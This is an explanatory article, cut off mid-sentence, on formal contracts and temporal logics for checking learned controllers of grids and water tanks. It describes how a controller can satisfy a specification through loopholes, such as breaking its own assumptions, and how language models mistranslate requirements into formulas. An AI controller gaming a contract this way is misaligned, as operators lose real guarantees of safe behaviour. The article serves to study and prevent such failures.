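# Formal preconditions, postconditions and invariants for learned controllers in energy and other infrastructure

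## What are preconditions, postconditions and invariants for a controller?

A controller is a device or program that regulates a physical process by reading measurements and setting pumps, valves, batteries, generators or switches in response. Engineers have traditionally written a controller's rules by hand, but a learned controller gets its rules from training. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour nobody can work out by reading its code. Researchers are now trying learned controllers on power grids, water systems, buildings and data centres, where one wrong setting can overflow a reservoir or black out a region.

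A formal contract states mathematically how a controller must behave. A precondition must be true before the controller acts, a postcondition must be true after it acts, and an invariant must be true throughout operation. "Formal" means that the conditions are precise enough for a computer to check. These ideas come from the study of ordinary programs and predate machine learning.

### Contracts for programs

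In 1969 C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for what a piece of program does. Textbooks now write it {P} C {Q} and call it a Hoare triple: if the condition P is true before the command C runs, then Q is true when C has finished. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. For example:

{x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

The command adds 1 to x, so if x is at least 0 beforehand, it is at least 1 afterwards. Hoare's rule for such commands works backwards, deriving the precondition from the postcondition by replacing x with its new value, x + 1. Here the postcondition x ≥ 1 becomes x + 1 ≥ 1, or x ≥ 0, which must be true at the start. The same method gives the safe settings of a pump in the tank example below.

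A program may repeat a loop any number of times, so reasoning about a loop also requires an invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass and after every pass. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, keeping a running remainder r and a count q. Both numbers change on every pass, but the invariant x = r + y × q stays true, so it is true when the loop ends.

In Hoare's notation, a triple describes a program's results only "provided that the program successfully terminates", so a program that never stops satisfies every postcondition. This hardly matters for a division routine, but the controller of a water supply is meant to keep running, so it would satisfy any postcondition however it behaved.

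Bertrand Meyer later turned these ideas into a software development method called design by contract, and built it into the programming language Eiffel. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* explains the method with an airline ticket. The passenger must reach the Santa Barbara airport at least five minutes before departure, with acceptable baggage and a paid ticket. The airline must then bring the passenger to Chicago, but it has no obligation to a passenger who arrives late. In software, the code that calls a routine must make the precondition true, and the routine must make the postcondition true.

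In the same guide's model of a chemical plant, a tank has a "fill" command. Its precondition is that the inlet valve is open and the outlet valve is closed, and its postcondition is that both valves are closed and the tank is full. An invariant for the whole tank defines "full" as a gauge reading between 97% and 103% of capacity. Under the guide's rule for replacements, a new version of a routine may keep or weaken the old precondition and keep or strengthen the old postcondition. The guide calls the reverse "dishonest subcontracting". An operator who replaces a hand-written controller with a learned one has good reason to insist on this rule. If the new controller needs better sensors or calmer weather than the old one did, those conditions may not hold.

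### From programs to plants

A controller is one part of a control loop. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists the parts as sensors that take measurements, a controller that computes commands from those measurements and set points (target values), and actuators, such as valves, breakers, switches and motors, that carry out the commands. Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, whether it is a tank, a building or a transmission network. Outside disturbances, such as a jump in demand or a cloud over a solar farm, change the plant's state and therefore the sensor readings, and the loop repeats.

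Unlike the "fill" command, the loop has no beginning or end. Customers, weather and other machines also affect the plant while the controller is running, so one check at the start is not enough. The precondition therefore becomes an assumption about the surroundings that has to hold over time, for example that demand stays within a certain range and the level sensor is never off by more than a centimetre. The postcondition becomes a guarantee about the controller over the same period. Engineers usually write both in temporal logics, formal languages with operators for "always" and "eventually".

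Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *Un modele générique de contrat*, gave an early general model of such contracts for embedded systems, centred on the behaviours of components. The form in use today is a pair, C = (A, G). As *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines it, A holds the assumptions on the component's inputs, and G holds the guarantees on its outputs whenever the assumptions hold. The contract is therefore the implication

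A ⇒ G

and a controller meets it when the implication is true of every behaviour the controller can produce. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) expresses the same thing with sets: each behaviour of the component must lie either in G or outside A. The surroundings have a test of their own to pass. They form a valid environment if all their behaviours lie in A. Proving the implication is thus half the job, and somebody still has to show that the real surroundings satisfy A before anyone can count on G.

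A contract requires its guarantees to hold only when its assumptions do, so a controller meets it trivially whenever an assumption fails. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) calls a contract ACTIVE when its assumptions and guarantees both hold, FAIL when the assumptions hold but the guarantees do not, and IDLE when the assumptions do not hold. An operator can't treat IDLE as a pass, because the guarantees may not hold in that state.

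*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples of how a specification can be satisfied without achieving its purpose. In the first, a flight control system must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the system could stop serving every plane and still satisfy its specification. In the second, a coach promises the team's owners a win provided no player gets injured, and can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Similarly, if the contract for a battery controller assumes that the battery stays connected, the controller can satisfy the contract by opening the battery's breaker. Assumptions are safer when they concern things the controller cannot influence.

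In *Contracts-based Control Integration into Software Systems*, Křikava, Collet and colleagues (2017) found that engineers who use feedback loops to manage software usually leave the loops' assumptions implicit and do not check systematically that they still hold in the running system. One such loop makes a web server deliver lower-quality content when its load rises above a target. Control theory can guarantee that the loop is stable and accurate, given certain bounds on the input data and the timing. To make these assumptions explicit and checkable, Křikava and colleagues applied design by contract to the loop itself, with preconditions, postconditions and invariants for each component.

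### A water tank

A constructed example shows all the parts at work. A tank with a floor area of 100 m² supplies a small town. The water level h must stay between 1 m, where the outlet starts to draw air, and 5 m, where the tank overflows. Once an hour a controller sets the inflow u to any value from 0 to 200 m³/h. The town's demand d lies between 50 and 150 m³/h, and the controller has no forecast of it. Since 100 m³ of water makes one metre of level, the level an hour later is

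h′ = h + (u − d) / 100

Hoare's backward step applies here almost unchanged. The condition wanted afterwards is 1 ≤ h′ ≤ 5, and it has to hold for every demand in the range. The danger of running low is greatest when demand is 150:

h + (u − 150) / 100 ≥ 1, which gives u ≥ 250 − 100h

The danger of overflowing is greatest when demand is 50:

h + (u − 50) / 100 ≤ 5, which gives u ≤ 550 − 100h

Together with the limits of the pump, the permitted inflow is

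max(0, 250 − 100h) ≤ u ≤ min(200, 550 − 100h)

| Level now (m) | Lowest permitted inflow (m³/h) | Highest permitted inflow (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 150 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 200 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 200 |
| 4.8 | 0 | 70 |
| 5.0 | 0 | 50 |

When the tank level is 1.5 m, the controller must pump at least 100 m³/h, and at 4.8 m it may pump no more than 70 m³/h. Around the middle of the tank, any pumping rate is allowed.

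The precondition is that the level is between 1 and 5 m at the start of the hour. A separate assumption is that demand stays between 50 and 150 m³/h. The postcondition is that the chosen inflow is in the permitted range. The invariant is that the level is between 1 and 5 m at every moment, including between decisions. The calculation above shows this only for the end of the hour. It also holds during the hour because, while the inflow is constant, the worst possible level at each moment lies on a straight line from the starting level to the worst possible final level, and both of those are within the limits.

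The permitted range is never empty for a level between 1 and 5 m, so each hour ends at a level from which a safe choice exists for the next hour. An invariant that each step preserves in this way is called inductive.

Now suppose the fire brigade opens its hydrants and demand rises to 250 m³/h. The level is 1.5 m, and the controller has chosen an inflow of 100 m³/h, the lowest permitted value. An hour later the tank is empty, but the controller has still met its contract because the assumption about demand was false. An inflow of 200 m³/h would also have met the contract, and would have left the level at 1 m.

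### Learned controllers and the limits of testing

Any controller that stays within the permitted range is acceptable, including a learned one. At mid-level, the range of 0 to 200 m³/h leaves plenty of room to pump when electricity is cheap, and training is good at finding such savings.

Learned controllers come in three main kinds. The simplest is a neural network trained on examples, often to imitate an existing controller. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) uses this method for microgrids, which are small local grids that can run on their own.

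Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with trial and error. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, describe the set-up. At each step the learner observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

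V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen and the discount factor γ usually makes later rewards count for less.

The newest kind of learned controller is the language-model agent, which chooses its next step from a prompt and often acts by calling software tools. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* therefore applies contracts to the sequence of tool calls. *LLMs are Few-Shot Decision-Makers* (2026) applies language models to frequency control in microgrids.

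The E in the formula for reinforcement learning means that policies are judged by their average reward, so a policy that does slightly better on ordinary days but wrecks a transformer once in ten years can still score higher than a safer one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports that learned agents do well under normal conditions in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. It also warns that standard reinforcement learning gives no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions, especially in rare disturbances, and notes that real grids still make little use of it. Researchers often respond by building the limits into training. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) turns hard limits on voltage and line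 heating into cost signals. These costs can make violations rarer but do not rule them out, because the training still trades one quantity against another.

Testing does not close the gap either. Suppose a learned controller for the tank sets an inflow of 60 m³/h when the level is 1.5 m. In a test with a typical demand of 100 m³/h, the level ends at 1.1 m and the controller passes. It passes at every demand up to 110 m³/h, but at 150 m³/h the level drops to 0.6 m and it fails. A careful tester would find this fault, because the tank has only one measurement and one disturbance. A controller with twenty measurements, each with just ten possible values, has 10²⁰ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about three million years. Hoare made the general point about ordinary programs in 1969, when he wrote that a programmer tries a reasonably wide variety of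 cases and then believes that the program will always work.

Tests can still support a statement about probability. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a verification tool for systems with learned components, runs random simulations, counts how many satisfy the contract, and computes a lower bound on the probability that it holds, at a chosen level of confidence. With the standard statistical formula it uses, 1,000 simulated hours without a failure support the claim that the contract holds in at least 99.7% of hours, with 95% confidence. That still allows the contract to fail in about 26 hours a year. Vin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound applies to the simulated system, which may differ from the real one, and that retraining or fine-tuning a component can invalidate the whole analysis. A proof that A ⇒ G holds for every behaviour leaves no untested cases, although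 it too relies on a model of the plant.

### Terms from the power grid

A contract for a grid controller sets limits on quantities that have their own terminology. A bus is a point in the network where generators, loads (consumers), lines and transformers connect. In *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data*, Britto, Spina and colleagues (2026) built a model of the eastern US grid with 21,697 buses.

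Power flow is the way electricity distributes itself over the lines between buses. It is determined by physics, so an operator cannot send power from a particular generator to a particular customer. When a line trips, its power shifts to the remaining lines. For example, if two identical parallel lines carry 60 MW each and one trips, the other carries 120 MW without any action by the controller. If each line can bear only 100 MW, the remaining line is now above its limit. The exact power flow equations are nonlinear, so researchers often use a linear approximation called the "DC" model. It fixes every voltage at its nominal value and leaves out reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that swings back and forth without doing useful work. A guarantee based on the DC model alone can therefore cover line loads but not voltages.

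A line rating is the most power a line may carry. If the line carries more, the metal overheats and the line can sag dangerously close to the ground. FERC, the US energy regulator, notes that ratings can change with the weather, and its Order No. 881 requires transmission providers to adjust them for air temperature when they evaluate near-term service. The limit in an invariant such as "the flow stays below the rating" therefore changes over time.

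Engineers give voltage in per unit (pu), as a fraction of its nominal value. On a 230 kV bus, 1 pu is 230 kV and 0.9 pu is 207 kV. Per-unit values let a single condition, such as 0.9 ≤ V ≤ 1.1, apply to buses with very different nominal voltages.

Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes per second, nominally 60 Hz in the United States and 50 Hz in Europe. Like the water level in the tank, it falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. It is nearly the same at all buses of a connected grid, whereas voltage and line flow vary from place to place.

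*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) uses these quantities to define a transmission system's "normal state". Voltages and power flows must be within their security limits, and the frequency must be close enough to its nominal value, among other conditions.

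## In which languages are such contracts written?

Great Britain's grid frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz by law, and between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz under stricter operational limits, as Monir, Sadabadi and Soudjani report in *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025). An operator could turn the two lower limits into a recovery rule that requires the frequency to return to at least 49.8 Hz within 60 seconds of falling below 49.5 Hz. This rule contains numeric thresholds, a trigger and a deadline, and contract languages differ in how easily they express each.

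### Conditions on a single step

The tank contract uses first-order logic, which has variables for numbers, comparisons, "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). In this language, the claim that a safe inflow always exists is

∀h ∈ [1, 5] ∃u ∈ [0, 200] ∀d ∈ [50, 150]: 1 ≤ h + (u − d)/100 ≤ 5

The order of the quantifiers matters because, if ∀d came before ∃u, the controller could choose the inflow after learning the demand, which is easier than its real task. Solvers can settle such statements automatically when the arithmetic is linear. The usual formats for properties of neural networks also express statements of this kind. Differential dynamic logic extends the approach to plants that change continuously.

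A single-step condition relates one moment to the next, so a deadline 60 seconds away does not fit directly. An engineer can get around this with a timer c that starts at 0 and counts the seconds since a dip began. With one frequency reading f per second, the timer's new value c′ is

- 0 if f ≥ 49.8
- c + 1 if f < 49.8 and either c > 0 or f < 49.5
- 0 otherwise

The recovery rule is then the invariant c ≤ 60, which captures the rule only if the engineer has designed the timer correctly. Temporal logics remove the need to design a timer by hand.

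### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite sequences of moments. At each moment, every basic statement, or proposition, is either true or false. X p means that p is true at the next moment, F p that it is true now or at some later moment, and G p that it is true from now on. The formula p U q means that q becomes true at some point and p is true until then. If "low" stands for f < 49.5 and "ok" for f ≥ 49.8, the recovery rule without its deadline is

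G(low → F ok)

A recovery after a week would satisfy this formula. With one reading per second, an engineer can add the deadline by listing every permitted moment: ok ∨ X ok ∨ XX ok and so on, up to sixty X's in a row.

Thresholds are harder to express, because LTL has only the names "low" and "ok", not the numbers behind them. Frequencies of 49.4 Hz and 40 Hz are both "low". *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (2026) gives this as a reason why LTL suits ride-through rules poorly. These rules require equipment to keep running through a brief voltage dip, and consist of numeric limits with deadlines. Metric Temporal Logic adds deadlines to LTL, but it also works with true-or-false propositions.

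The deadline also determines whether a monitor can ever detect a violation. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) defines a safety property as one whose every violation becomes final after finitely many steps. Without a deadline, G(low → F ok) is a liveness property, which means that any finite series of readings can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. However long the frequency has been low, it might still recover, so no monitor could ever report a violation. With the 60-second deadline, the rule becomes a safety property, and 61 readings are enough to show a violation.

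### The GR(1) fragment

A computer can also construct a controller directly from its contract, a process called synthesis. Bloem and colleagues treat this as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system responds. A formula is realizable if some system can satisfy it whatever the environment does. For full LTL, finding such a system can take doubly exponential time. The classic method converts the formula into an automaton (a diagram of states and transitions) and then makes it deterministic, and each conversion can increase the size exponentially. If the time grew as 2^(2ⁿ), a formula of length 5 would take about four billion steps, and one of length 6 about 18 billion billion.

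Bloem and colleagues avoid this by restricting the formulas. Their fragment is called General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), and its central form is

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

GF p means that p is true infinitely often. For example, a microgrid's contract might require the battery to be full infinitely often if the solar panels produce a surplus infinitely often. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* also allows the assumptions and the guarantees to each include an initial condition and an invariant. The tank contract fits this form. Its starting level is an initial condition, its demand range is an assumed invariant, and its level limits are a guaranteed invariant.

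A system with N states needs on the order of mnN² steps. Each step computes all the states from which the game can reach a given set in one move, much like the backward calculation of safe inflows for the tank. With two assumptions, three guarantees and 1,000 states, that is about six million steps. The method is fast because the engineer supplies assumptions and guarantees that are already simple and deterministic, so neither of the slow conversions is necessary. The resulting controller works towards q₁, then q₂ and so on, and starts again after the last. If the environment blocks its way, it only has to remain where one of the assumptions stays false, so it can use the same loophole as the coach who injures a player.

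In exchange, GR(1) is less expressive than LTL. Suppose an operator promises a hospital that if it requests power again and again, it will receive power again and again, and separately promises the same to a waterworks. Each promise is an implication, and a GR(1) specification allows only one implication of this kind. The recovery rule can be expressed in GR(1) because the timer turns it into an invariant, but the timer's 61 permitted values can multiply the number of states by 61 and the computational effort by about 3,700.

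The original GR(1) synthesis method also needs variables with finitely many values. Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem have since extended it to systems with arithmetic and infinitely many states.

### Contract automata

A grid operator may expect a controller to behave differently in normal operation and after a fault. In *Contract Automata*, Weigl, Bachmeier and colleagues (2024) write contracts as diagrams of such modes, connected by arrows that each carry an assumption and a guarantee. The recovery rule needs two modes. The version below adds assumptions about generator failures that are not in the rule.

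| Mode | Assumption | Guarantee | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | At most one generator fails | f ≥ 49.5 and c = 0 | Normal |
| Normal | At most one generator fails | f < 49.5 and c = 1 | Recovering |
| Recovering | No generator fails | f ≥ 49.8 and c = 0 | Normal |
| Recovering | No generator fails | f < 49.8, and c is one more than before and at most 60 | Recovering |

Compliance is again defined as a game. In each round the environment chooses an input and the system responds. The environment wins if the response breaks the guarantee on every applicable arrow, and the system wins if the input matches none of the assumptions. If a second generator fails during recovery, the system therefore wins immediately, whatever it does next. An engineer who wants protection in that case has to add an arrow for it.

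### Signal Temporal Logic

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) has both numbers and deadlines built in. Its core grammar is

φ ::= ⊤ | μ(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

The symbol ⊤ is always true, and μ is a function of the measured values x, such as f − 49.5. The last form means that φ₂ becomes true between a and b time units from now, and φ₁ is true until then. "Eventually" and "always" are abbreviations: F[a,b] φ stands for ⊤ U[a,b] φ, and G[a,b] φ for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ. The whole recovery rule now fits on one line:

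G(f ≥ 49.5 ∨ F[0,60] f ≥ 49.8)

In words, at every moment either the frequency is at least 49.5 Hz or it reaches 49.8 Hz within 60 seconds.

Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, developed a way to measure how well a signal satisfies such a formula. This measure is called robustness and has the symbol ρ. Monir and colleagues define it recursively, so that the robustness of a formula at time t follows from that of its parts:

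- ρ(⊤, t) = +∞
- ρ(μ(x) ≥ 0, t) = μ(xₜ)
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ₁ ∧ φ₂, t) = min(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t))
- ρ(φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, t) = the maximum, over all i from a to b, of min(ρ(φ₂, t+i), the minimum of ρ(φ₁, t+j) over 0 ≤ j < i)

It follows that "always" takes the minimum over its time window, while "eventually" takes the maximum. "Or" takes the larger of its two values.

Three frequency samples might be 50.0, 49.7 and 49.6 Hz. For "always at least 49.5 Hz", the margins are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 Hz, and the robustness is their minimum, 0.1 Hz. For "eventually at least 49.8 Hz", the margins are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2 Hz, and the robustness is their maximum, 0.2 Hz, so this formula is true only because of the first sample.

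The recovery rule combines both operations. In the example below, the operator samples the frequency every 20 seconds, and the frequency stays at 49.9 Hz after the last row.

| Time (s) | f (Hz) | f − 49.5 | Largest f − 49.8 in the next 60 s | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 49.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 49.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 49.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
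| 80 | 49.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The smallest value in the last column is 0.1, so the grid satisfies the rule with a margin of 0.1 Hz. But the frequency returns above 49.8 Hz only at the very end of the 60 seconds. If it recovered one sample later, the robustness would drop to −0.1. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) therefore studies a separate margin for timing.

Robustness has other pitfalls. For a formula about both voltage and frequency, it is the minimum of a number in per unit and a number in hertz, which means little unless the engineer scales them first. A robustness of zero is also ambiguous. *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026), which applies STL to AC-DC power conversion, counts a formula as satisfied exactly when its robustness is zero or more. But at 49.5 Hz, "f ≥ 49.5" and its negation both have robustness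 zero, and only the first is true. Monir and colleagues avoid this by requiring a small positive margin.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that robustness, although it is a number, is hard to use directly as a reward for reinforcement learning. Robustness depends on the history of the signal, whereas standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant. The paper therefore converts the formula into an automaton with a clock and rewards the learner according to the automaton's state, which stores the relevant history much as the timer c does for a dip.

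### Structured English

Few power engineers write temporal logic. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write a restricted form of English, called FRETish, and translates it into formulas. The recovery rule in FRETish is:

*upon frequency < 49.5 Grid shall within 60 seconds satisfy frequency >= 49.8*

Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) describe the grammar in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*. A sentence must name a component and a response, joined by "shall". It may also give a scope (the operating modes in which the requirement applies), a condition, a probability and a timing. FRET looks up a prepared formula for the sentence's combination of these four optional parts and fills in the variables.

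In FRET, "upon" refers to the moment a condition becomes true, and "whenever" to every moment it is true. If a battery controller "shall immediately satisfy charging = 0" upon an overload, it may resume charging a second later, even with the overload still present. With "whenever", it may not resume until the overload ends. If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", which sets no deadline.

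FRET cannot express every requirement. Mavridou and colleagues could express 334 of the 391 probabilistic requirements they collected, or about 85%. Most of the others needed features that FRET lacks, such as a time window that does not start at zero. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) note that FRET also has no quantifiers over time-dependent statements, so a requirement about "every breaker in the substation" needs a workaround. Their case studies also show that prose requirements can leave out a lot. An aerospace company supplied 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller, and these became 42 after discussions with the company's experts and a study of its test cases.

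Even specialists make mistakes in the formulas. Mavridou and colleagues tested their translations by generating random models, working out separately what the answer should be, and comparing it with the answer from a model checker, a program that checks formulas against models. The tests revealed an error in requirements that apply only in a certain mode, where the faulty formula imposed its condition only if the mode eventually ended. For a microgrid cut off from the main grid, a frequency limit "in island mode" would not have applied if the microgrid never reconnected. A reader could easily have missed the difference between the correct and incorrect formulas because they looked so similar.

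### Translation by language models

Language models can translate ordinary prose directly into linear temporal logic, but they often make mistakes. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 requirements to six models, five times each. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2, and about a quarter of all 450 formulas were wrong. The most common fault was leaving out part of the requirement, which happened in 32 cases. In 23 cases the formula could be true even when the system broke the requirement.

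One requirement permitted a manual override except under two special conditions. GPT 5-mini wrote a formula under which the system must permit the override whenever neither condition applies. The formula doesn't restrict the system when either condition applies, so a system that always permits the override satisfies it. Across all six models, 17% of the attempts at this requirement were correct, and four models failed on all five attempts.

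STL is harder still, because the translator also has to get the numbers right. "Half an hour" becomes 1,800 seconds, and 10,000 feet becomes 3,048 metres. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to leave such conversions to ordinary programs. People who checked 100 of its translations from English accepted 53%, compared with 53% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for DeepSeek-V4. Only 26% of Claude's translations matched the reference formulas in an automatic comparison, largely because that comparison rejects correct formulas written in a different form. Newer models may do better, but an error rate near one half is far too high for unchecked use on a power grid.

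Automatic validators catch the simplest errors. Ye and colleagues use them to check syntax, time intervals, signal names and unit conversions. They cannot check whether a well-formed formula has the intended meaning. To help people check the meaning, Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain which part of the sentence corresponds to which part of the formula, and they recommend a tool that draws the formula as a timeline. However, a model's explanation may repeat the misreading that produced the formula.

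Asking a model several times helps only if someone can choose among the answers. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, each model produced at least one correct formula in five attempts for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but recognizing the correct one takes some knowledge of temporal logic. A model checker can make this easier by checking whether two LTL formulas are equivalent and, if they are not, producing a sequence of events that satisfies only one of them. The engineer then only has to judge whether that sequence is acceptable. Mavridou and colleagues discuss structured English as an intermediate step between a language model and the logic. An engineer can read a FRETish sentence before FRET turns it into a formula.

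### Correct formulas for the wrong requirement

A contract can be perfectly well formed and still miss its purpose. Suppose the frequency falls to 49.4 Hz, touches 49.8 Hz for one second within the minute, and then sinks to 49.6 Hz for the rest of the day. This satisfies the recovery rule, because 49.6 Hz never triggers it again. The operator presumably wanted the frequency to stay up, which requires a second operator inside the first:

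G(f ≥ 49.5 ∨ F[0,60] G[0,600] f ≥ 49.8)

Now the frequency must get back to 49.8 Hz within a minute and remain there for ten minutes.

The usual automatic checks, for consistency and realizability, would not have found this fault, because the original recovery rule could pass both. A consistency check tests whether any behaviour satisfies all the requirements together. This check is particularly important for assumptions, because if they contradict one another, no environment satisfies them and every controller meets the contract. Mallozzi (2021), in *Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, uses contracts to find gaps and conflicts of this kind in sets of requirements. Realizability is a stricter test, and *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) lists it among FRET's functions. If demand on the water tank could reach 250 m³/h, the contract would still be consistent, since demand might happen to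 stay low. It would not be realizable, because a steady demand of 250 m³/h drains the tank even with the pump at its maximum of 200 m³/h.

A vacuity check detects formulas that are true only because their trigger never occurs. If a sensor reports in millihertz, a dip to 49.4 Hz arrives as 49,400. The condition f < 49.5 is then never true, and the grid passes every test of the recovery rule. An engineer can check for this by replacing the required response with something impossible. If the system still satisfies the formula, the result does not depend on the response. Probabilities can hide the same problem. If dips occur in 1% of runs and the controller never recovers from them, the statement "if there is a dip, the frequency recovers" is still true in 99% of runs. Mavridou and colleagues therefore apply the probability only to the response, after the condition.

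Example traces are the best protection against a misunderstood requirement. The engineer collects behaviours that the contract should accept and others that it should reject, such as the day at 49.6 Hz, and checks whether the formula does so. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* corrects a fault of this kind in an earlier contract for a self-driving vehicle. That contract assumed that urgent hazards would clear again and again, and that warnings would too. Both assumptions hold if hazards and warnings alternate forever, but then the vehicle can never move. The corrected version assumes that both are absent at the same time, again and again.

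Someone who knows the plant has to make these judgements, and they take time. In *Validating Industrial Requirements with a Contract-Based Approach*, Bernaerts, Oakes and colleagues generate STL automatically from standard sentence patterns, but an engineer must first interpret the prose. One of their automotive requirements gives t_MIN_REQ as both the minimum and the maximum duration of a pulse, so, read literally, it allows only a pulse of exactly that length. Mavridou and colleagues and their industrial partner needed about 30 hours of discussion, over several months, to confirm that the formulas for 21 aviation requirements meant what the engineers had intended.

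## What does a real grid rule look like as a contract?

Researchers at the University of Michigan and New York University have translated a Texas grid rule into STL and computed controllers from the translation. The rule requires data centres to ride through brief rises in voltage as well as dips. *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* describes their system, SolVRT, which covers every step from the rule's text to a controller in simulation.

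### Why the rules exist

A short circuit on a transmission line causes a brief voltage drop, called a sag, in the surrounding area until circuit breakers isolate the line. Data centres protect their servers from sags with uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which switch the load to batteries and, if necessary, to diesel generators. This keeps the servers running, but the grid suddenly loses a large consumer.

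On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. The breakers at each end tried three times to reconnect the line, causing six voltage sags in 82 seconds. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, reports that each sag lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and lowered the voltage to between 0.25 and 0.40 pu. Many data centres had controls that counted sags. Typically, three sags within a minute would move the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. In total, about 1,500 MW of load disconnected, none of it by the grid's own equipment. About 1,260 MW of that load dropped off at the third sag and stayed off for hours.

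A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, when a conductor on another 230 kV line in Virginia pulled out of its sleeve. The breakers again worked as designed. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected first. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than PJM's total of about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss in its history. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives a peak frequency of 60.092 Hz. The customers returned their load within 30 minutes. Neither event caused serious harm, but losses on this scale are new to a grid whose planners mainly prepared for the sudden loss of generators.

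### The Texas rule

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The state's utility commission approved ERCOT's ride-through rule for "large computational loads" on 9 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains the adopted text, with this table of voltages at the point where the site connects to the grid:

| Grid voltage (pu) | Minimum ride-through time |
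|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None |
| 1.10 to 1.20 | 1 s |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | Continuous |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2 s |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.5 s |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.25 s |
| Below 0.35 | 0.15 s |

Each of the six sags of 2024 was short enough for this table to require ride-through. The rule also prohibits schemes that disconnect a site based only on a count of such sags. If the equipment needs such a scheme, the site must withstand at least six sags in 90 seconds, a limit the Virginia sequence would just have stayed within.

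A site that fails must report the cause within 90 days of ERCOT's request, submit a plan within another 90 days and normally carry it out within 180 more. ERCOT may order a site off the grid if it poses an imminent risk. Sites that were already drawing power on 14 November 2025 are exempt, as are some that had signed and funded their connections by then. Certain later modifications end the exemption.

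Industry groups dispute ERCOT's authority over retail customers, and E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reported in July that litigation could follow. By November, the first facilities built to the standard were about to come online, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Virginia will wait longer for a comparable rule. NERC must submit a first set of national standards for computational loads by the end of 2026, but Wharton does not expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027.

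### One assumption and three guarantees

SolVRT treats the grid's voltage as the environment and the data centre as the component. It concentrates on voltage sags, which are harder to ride through than rises. The contract uses three measured signals: the grid voltage v_g at the connection point, the lowest voltage v_i at the servers' internal buses, and the power p that the site draws from the grid. The sag begins at time t_f, when v_g falls below 0.9 pu, and ends at t_r, when v_g returns to that level. The site's power just before the sag is p_pre.

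The assumption is that the sag is no deeper or longer than the table allows. SolVRT's own specification language stores this as a list of voltage bands and durations. In STL, with time counted in seconds from the start of the sag, it could be written as

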